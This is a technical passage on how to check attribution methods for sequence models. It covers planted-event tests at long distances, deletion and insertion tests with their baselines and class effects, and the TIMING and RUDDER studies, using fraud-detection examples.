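The design of a task can also favour one method. In the original adding problem, separate markers show the network which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it was unclear what score a marker should receive. This is a reasonable way to get a clean answer, but it also removes events that act mainly by opening gates. The all-to-signal rule gives such events no credit. In the work that included the coin game, Arras and colleagues explain that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. The rule ranked first on the arithmetic tasks but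 failed on the coin game. The synthetic test of GroupSegment-SHAP, described earlier, similarly favoured that method.

Most of these tests also cover short distances. In the arithmetic tasks, the first relevant number comes on average only about nine steps before the end of a test sequence. A method that passes these tasks could still fail at 200 steps because small errors accumulate, sampling noise grows with the number of events, or pruning merges the relevant event with others.

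### A test at the distance of interest

An analyst who wants to explain a fraud model's use of events 200 steps back can build a test for that distance:

1. **Plant the event.** Take real histories with more than 200 events. In each one, place either a password change or an ordinary login 200 steps before the prediction, chosen at random, and let this choice alone determine the label. Remove features that summarise the past, such as the number of days since the last password change, so that no later event reveals the answer.
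2. **Train several networks.** Use the same architecture and size as the model in question. If training fails at 200 steps, start with a gap of 20 and lengthen it gradually. Discard any network whose accuracy on new histories is close to chance, since a score of zero for the planted event would then be correct.
3. **Confirm the answer for each network.** Swap the planted event for the alternative and rerun the network. The prediction should switch. Then replace other events with similar real ones, which should have little effect.
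4. **Apply the attribution method.** Use the background, sampling budget and pruning tolerance intended for the real model. Record how often the planted event has the highest score and what share of the total absolute score it receives. In a history of 201 events, a random ranking puts it first 0.5% of the time. With 500 histories, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.
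5. **Change how the event acts.** In one version, let the password change count only if a large transfer follows. If the output is 1 with both events and 0 otherwise, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, while a method that ignores gates may give the password change nothing. In another version, include two password changes, either of which is enough. Occlusion should then give both a score of zero, and Shapley values should divide the credit between them.
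6. **Include a control.** Insert password changes that have no effect on the label, train new networks and confirm by rerunning them that they ignore these events. A method that still gives the password changes high scores is responding to how unusual the event is.
7. **Vary the distance.** Repeat the test at 10, 50 and 200 steps to find where the method stops working.

For Shapley methods, the analyst should also calculate the exact values with the same background, treating each planted event as a separate player and merging all other events into one. With two planted events, this takes only eight model runs per history. If the exact values differ from the expected answer, the cause is the background or how the network handles altered sequences. If TimeSHAP's scores differ from the exact values, sampling or pruning may be the cause, although merging events can also change the scores slightly.

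A method that fails this test at 200 steps gives no good evidence about events at that distance. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method, as Arras and colleagues say of their own test. The real model may store a password change differently from the test networks, just as the two pair-finding networks reach the same answers with different states.

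## Checking an explanation of a trained model

Analysts do not have a list of the events a deployed model uses, as they do for a known-answer task, so they have to check its explanations in other ways. The table lists six checks in the order to run them. The quick ones come first because they detect calculation errors and heavy sampling noise, either of which would make the later results meaningless.

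| Check | What a failure suggests | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A numerical or coding error | One model run on the background |
| Repeat runs | Too few samples | The same explanation several times |
| Randomised weights | The scores reflect the input or the architecture, not what the model learned | An explanation of a second network |
| Deletion and insertion | The ranking doesn't match the model's response | One model run per deleted or restored event |
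| Retraining without the marked events | The task doesn't need those events | Training new models |
| Use in a further task | The scores don't help with that task | Depends on the task |

### Checks on the calculation

If a method is meant to satisfy completeness, the analyst should first check that its scores add up to the required total. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with completeness built in pass this check trivially. TimeSHAP is one of these methods, so the check can catch only coding errors in its case.

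The analyst should then repeat the explanation with new coalitions and new background samples. TimeSHAP scores can vary between runs by as much as their mean. If the top event keeps changing, a deletion test will mostly measure noise. Integrated gradients with a fixed background gives the same scores every time. The analyst can test such a method by adding slight noise to the input and measuring how much the scores change, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does for image models.

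The same paper describes a common check that adds random noise to the network's layers and recomputes the scores for the same input. If the scores hardly change, they cannot reflect what the model learned in training. If they do change, that is only weak evidence that they reflect what it learned, since a method that returned new random numbers each time would also pass.

Distance complicates this check in recurrent models. An LSTM with small random weights and zero biases has forget gates near 0.5, so its cells keep about a millionth of their content after 20 steps. In a trained model that relies on recent events, attribution scores can fall similarly steeply with distance. The two models' scores would then correlate strongly over the whole history, even if they ranked events at similar distances differently. The analyst should therefore also compare the scores within narrow ranges of distance.

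### A deletion test step by step

A deletion test replaces events with background one at a time, highest score first, and runs the model after each replacement until no real event is left. If the ranking is good, the output falls early, so the area under the curve of output against the share of events deleted is small. An insertion test starts with background events and restores the real ones in the same order, so a larger area is better.

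Suppose a fraud model outputs 0.05 when all five events in a history are replaced with background. The current transfer adds 0.45, a password change four steps back adds 0.30, and a login from a new device three steps back adds 0.10. The two events between the login and the transfer add nothing. The first row below is for an explanation that gives exactly these scores.

| Order of deletion | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 deletions | Area |
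|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.90, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.235 |
| Lowest score first | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.715 |
| Random (average) | 0.90, 0.73, 0.56, 0.39, 0.22, 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Most recent first | 0.90, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.435 |

Each deletion covers a fifth of the events, and the first and last outputs count half, so the first area is $0.2 \times (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.235$. This area means little without controls, so *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) includes both a random and a reversed ranking.

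Restoring the two highest-scoring events leaves the same sequence as deleting the three lowest, so with the same background the insertion area is also 0.715. Several measures summarize these two curves in different ways. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, giving 0.48 here. The degradation score averages the gap between the lowest-first and highest-first curves. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after deleting the top few events (0.75 for the top two), and sufficiency is the fall when only those events remain (0.10).

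The word-deletion test by Arras and colleagues on a bidirectional LSTM shows why the sign of a score matters. For misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest scores for the correct class, which should raise accuracy. Occlusion did best, and the squared gradient did worse than a random order. Squaring removes the gradient's sign, so the lowest values mark unimportant words instead of evidence against the class. Removing the words and replacing them with zeros gave similar results.

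### How the replacement affects the result

Deleting 20 events from a history replaces them with 20 background events, a combination that may never occur in a real customer's history. The output can then fall because the input is unusual, even if the deleted events did not matter. In *Predictive Surprise*, the classifier's input is a set of weights for each segment of a series, and the original deletion test replaced them all with zeros. The paper adds equal weights and the average training weights for that position as alternative replacements.

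Replacing part of the input can also change how the model processes the rest. In one DNA model examined in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), masking 20 to 50 letters changed how the model split the sequence into tokens and produced 1.28 to 1.67 times as many. The deletion curve therefore mixed the effect of losing evidence with the effect of the new tokenization. For one protein, deletion had no detectable effect, which is consistent with the output having no room to fall. An analyst should therefore report the output on the full background along with the area.

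A method also has an advantage when the test replaces inputs with the method's own background values. For example, suppose the model is $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ and the inputs are $(3, 1)$. Replacing the first input with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing the second lowers it by 2. If the inputs are instead replaced with their averages, 2.5 and −1, the output falls by 0.5 and 4, so the correct order reverses. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the best method differs between replacements even for linear models. It tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images with a convolutional network, and their ranking depended heavily on the replacement.

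*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that scores inputs by zeroing them should in theory set the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests. Strictly, this is true only for the first deletion, and only if the test also uses zeros. Such a method gives redundant events no credit, so it may delete them last. To reduce the method's advantage, the analyst can run the test with several backgrounds, including at least one that none of the methods uses.

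### Results that differ between classes

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that a deletion test can work for one class and fail for another. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four datasets with series of 96 to 500 steps. They ranked the steps in 300 test series per class with five attribution methods, then replaced up to half of the steps using six rules and, in addition, a range of constant values.

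In one typical case, integrated gradients, occlusion and a gradient version of SHAP had clearly positive degradation scores for one class and scores near zero for the other. Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may associate the replacement value with a class. If it associates a stretch of zeros with class 0, putting zeros into a class 0 series cannot lower the probability of class 0, however good the ranking is. They also cite a comparison of 16 replacement rules in which, for most datasets, at most 60% of series changed their predicted class.

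They propose subtracting a penalty from the average score. For two classes with scores $D_0$ and $D_1$ and equal numbers of series, the full penalty gives

$$\frac{D_0 + D_1}{2} - \frac{|D_0 - D_1|}{2} = \min(D_0, D_1),$$

so the adjusted score is simply that of the worse class. Under this measure, most of the replacement rules that had looked best fell to around zero or below.

These results do not cover recurrent models, but fraud models could have the same problem. An average event resembles ordinary behaviour, so deleting events from a legitimate history may barely change the output. If the test set has 50 legitimate histories for every fraudulent one, the average result mostly reflects cases where no ranking could do well. Reporting results separately for alerts and non-alerts avoids this.

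### Deletion against known answers

The low scores for one class could mean that the explanations for that class were worse or that the deletion test worked less well on it. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities on eight synthetic datasets in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each series had 150 steps of noise, with a level shift, pulse, wave or trend added at a random position. In four datasets the added pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They used the same two network types and three methods: gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

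Explanations were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when measured by overlap with the true position of the pattern, but better for class 0 in six when measured by deletion. The average rank correlation between the two measures across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

This disagreement shows that a good deletion score is not evidence that a method has found where the signal lies in the data. It does not prove that the deletion test is wrong, since Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only part of a pattern, such as the edge of a level shift.

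In a March follow-up, Baer (2026) provides a software package, *xaitimesynth*, but no new experiments. The package generates series with patterns planted at recorded positions and calculates eight measures of how well an explanation agrees with them. Baer warns that a model with high accuracy may not rely on the planted pattern, because the generator may introduce other differences between the classes. Since the package records each position, an analyst could also calculate results by distance from the end of the series.

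Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be faithful to. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* concludes that a single score per input cannot faithfully explain a time-series model across a whole dataset. Its criterion draws on Granger causality, which is about whether the past of one series helps predict another. Deletion tests cannot settle this disagreement because they only compare rankings.

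### Cancelling effects and the TIMING study

Deleting several events at once can hide their effects. Suppose an output of 0.50 falls to 0.20 when background replaces one event, then rises to 0.49 when it replaces another. Comparing only the start and the end gives a change of 0.01, although both events matter. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, add up the change at every step instead:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1,$$

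where $F$ gives the probabilities of all classes and $x_k$ is the input after deleting the $k$ values with the largest absolute scores. In the example, this cumulative prediction difference is $0.30 + 0.29 = 0.59$ for one class and 1.18 for both. A companion measure deletes the values with the smallest scores first, where less change is better.

This study mainly examines a recurrent model, a single-layer GRU, unlike the work by Baer and colleagues. The table shows results for predicting in-hospital deaths from patient records, with zeros as the replacement values. Extrmask and ContraLSP are newer methods that learn which values to mask. GradSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values.

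| Method | Cumulative difference, 50 values (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged after deleting 20% at once (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness × 100 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% | 0.1 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 | 97.5% | 0.6 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.2% | 23.4 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% | 1.6 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% | 12.7 |

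Integrated gradients scores well ahead of the newer methods on the cumulative measure, but Extrmask and ContraLSP come first on the ordinary measures. Much of this disagreement has to do with the signs of the attribution scores. When Jang and colleagues deleted the 10% of values with the largest absolute integrated-gradients scores, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they deleted the values with the most positive scores first, only 85.5% stayed the same, a lower share than for any of the newer methods they compared.

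The right deletion order depends on the purpose of the explanation. An analyst who wants to know what supports an alert should delete the inputs with positive scores first. The cumulative measure is better for finding all the inputs that raise or lower the output.

TIMING modifies integrated gradients. It keeps random segments of the series at their real values, moves only the remaining values from zero to their real levels, and averages over many random choices of segments. This makes the intermediate inputs closer to real data, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness. On the hospital data, TIMING's lead over integrated gradients was about as large as the standard error of either result.

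The choice of replacement value also seems to affect the scores. When Jang and colleagues replaced 10% of the values with zeros, TIMING scored 0.597, integrated gradients 0.549 and GradSHAP 0.522. When they used average values instead, the scores were 0.250, 0.243 and 0.250. The three gradient methods still scored well above Extrmask, at 0.154, but TIMING no longer led GradSHAP.

The cumulative measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between positive and negative scores can inflate it. This can happen when the output saturates, because alternation keeps the output in the range where each deletion still has an effect. Any erratic response to unrealistic inputs also adds to the total. On one synthetic dataset with known answers, TIMING had the highest cumulative difference but found fewer of the relevant values than ContraLSP, with an area under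 the recall curve of 0.434 against 0.851. None of these results distinguishes near events from distant ones.

### A deletion test matched for distance

In the five-event example, deleting the most recent events first gave an area of 0.435, better than the random order's 0.475, even though that ranking used no information about the model. The advantage can be much larger in longer histories. Suppose a history has 100 events and an output of 0.70. The current transaction adds 0.40, an event 80 steps back adds 0.20, and no other event matters. After ten deletions, a perfect ranking lowers the output to 0.10, and a random ranking lowers it to 0.64 on average. A recency ranking lowers it to 0.30, much further than the random ranking, even though it misses the distant event.

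In Bento and colleagues' fraud model, the last five events contribute most of the average score, so ranking events by recency alone would probably do well on a deletion test of the model's alerts.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares its attributions with a random order on 30 series. The attributions did significantly better on deletion and insertion for all five background samples. But the last few sales figures are often the best guide to the next one, so ranking the figures by recency might also beat a random order. The effect also varied widely between series, with a standard deviation for deletion about as large as the mean, so a good average is weak evidence that any single explanation is faithful.

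To test what a method knows about distant events, the analyst can compare events at similar distances:

1. Divide the history into bands, such as 5–9, 10–19, 20–49 and 50–99 steps before the prediction.
2. In each band, replace only the event with the largest absolute score and record the absolute change in output. All other events stay real.
3. Do the same for a random event from that band, if possible of the same type, since a method could otherwise pass by always scoring transactions above logins.
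4. Include the most recent event in the band as a second control, because a preference for recency can still help within a wide band.
5. Average the differences over many histories and report each band separately, with the number of histories.

In the 100-event example, a good method finds the event 80 steps back, in the last band, and that event changes the output by 0.20. A random event from that band changes the output by 0.004 on average, and the most recent one does not change it.

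If every event in a band has almost no effect, no ranking can do well there. The analyst can check for this by replacing the whole band, although opposing effects may cancel. If events are redundant, the test needs to replace several at once. Occlusion again has an advantage if it uses the same background as the test. A method that passes at 50–99 steps has correctly ranked the effects of distant events, but finding out what the state retained still requires the tests described earlier.

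The architecture of state-space models suggests a more specific control. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) explain VideoMamba, a model that scans a video in both directions. In its backward scan, the first frame comes immediately before the position from which the classifier reads, so a preference for recent inputs would favour the start of the video. They calculate how much each frame could influence that position, ignoring the frame's content and the sign of its effect, and divide the frame's score by the square root of this amount. An analyst could also rank the frames by this amount alone and use the ranking as a control. The ranking is not fully independent of the input, because the model's decay factors depend on the video.

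### Retraining without the marked events

Retraining should avoid the problem of unfamiliar replacements, because the new model is trained on histories that contain them. The analyst replaces the highest-scoring events in all training and test histories, trains a new model on the altered training histories, and measures how much accuracy drops on the altered test histories. As a control, the analyst repeats the procedure with random events at the same distances.

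However, the test describes the data more than the original model. Suppose the original model relied on a password change 50 steps back, and a later login from a new device contains the same information. The new model can learn to use the login instead and lose no accuracy, even though the explanation of the original model was correct. The gaps can also reveal the label. If the method marks enrolments in fraudulent histories and logins in legitimate ones, the new model may learn to recognise fraud from which events are missing.

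Retraining is therefore better for deciding which events to collect than for checking a single explanation. Baer and colleagues mention a compromise in which developers include perturbed sequences in the training data from the start. The deletion test then uses inputs similar to the training data, but it checks an explanation of a model that was trained for the test.

### Reward redistribution as a test through use

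An explanation can also be judged by whether it improves another task. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) used attribution to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. If the reward comes only at the end of a long episode, the program has trouble learning which actions led to it.

RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the total reward at every step of an episode. It then pays out the change in this prediction as an immediate reward:

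$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1},$$

where $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$. If the predictions are 0, 0, 60, 60 and 95 and the true total is 100, the program receives 60 at the third step, 35 at the fifth, and a final correction of 5. The total stays the same, so completeness holds.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered integrated gradients and relevance propagation for redistributing rewards in RUDDER but preferred differences between predictions, so RUDDER's success is not evidence for either of the first two methods. Both use information from later in the episode, which can make the redistributed rewards vary more. If the predictions are perfect, the differences between them equal asymmetric Shapley values computed in chronological order with conditional replacement. These differences show when the outcome became predictable, which may not be when the model stored the information.

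On three artificial tasks, RUDDER reached 90% of the best possible reward significantly faster than every method it was compared with, and its advantage grew with the reward delay. In one of these tasks, only the first two of 20 moves affected the final reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to a standard learning algorithm on 52 Atari games. With RUDDER, the algorithm learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. Neither split differs significantly from chance in a simple sign test ($p \approx 0.13$ and 0.49). The gains were clearest on four games with long delays.

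The improvement does not prove that each reward went to the right action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing rewards leaves the best strategy unchanged even when the redistribution is poor, so eventual success is not evidence of a good redistribution. Faster learning is better evidence, but moving rewards earlier might speed up learning even if many of them go to the wrong actions. A fair control would spread the same total reward evenly or at random over the episode.

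Learning speed also depends on how a program uses the scores. In the 20-move task, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave competing methods guidance based on the same redistribution, but RUDDER still learned much faster. They note that the LSTM has difficulty with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

### Expert agreement

An expert's approval shows that an explanation is plausible. A faithful explanation reflects what the model computes, which Sarpong and Commey contrast with what a human would do given the same input. A fraud analyst may approve a high attribution score for a password change that the model ignored, or reject a correct attribution score that reveals a flaw in the model.

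Jang and colleagues report that TIMING gave high scores to lactate for patients whose deaths the model predicted correctly, which fits medical knowledge. But a method that scored lactate highly for every patient would have looked equally convincing in those cases. Choosing correct predictions also favours plausible explanations, since the model is more likely to have used sensible evidence when it was right.

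Expert opinion would be more informative if the analyst showed experts explanations of both the real model and a copy trained on shuffled labels, without saying which is which. If the experts approve of both equally often, their approval is not evidence that the explanations describe the model.
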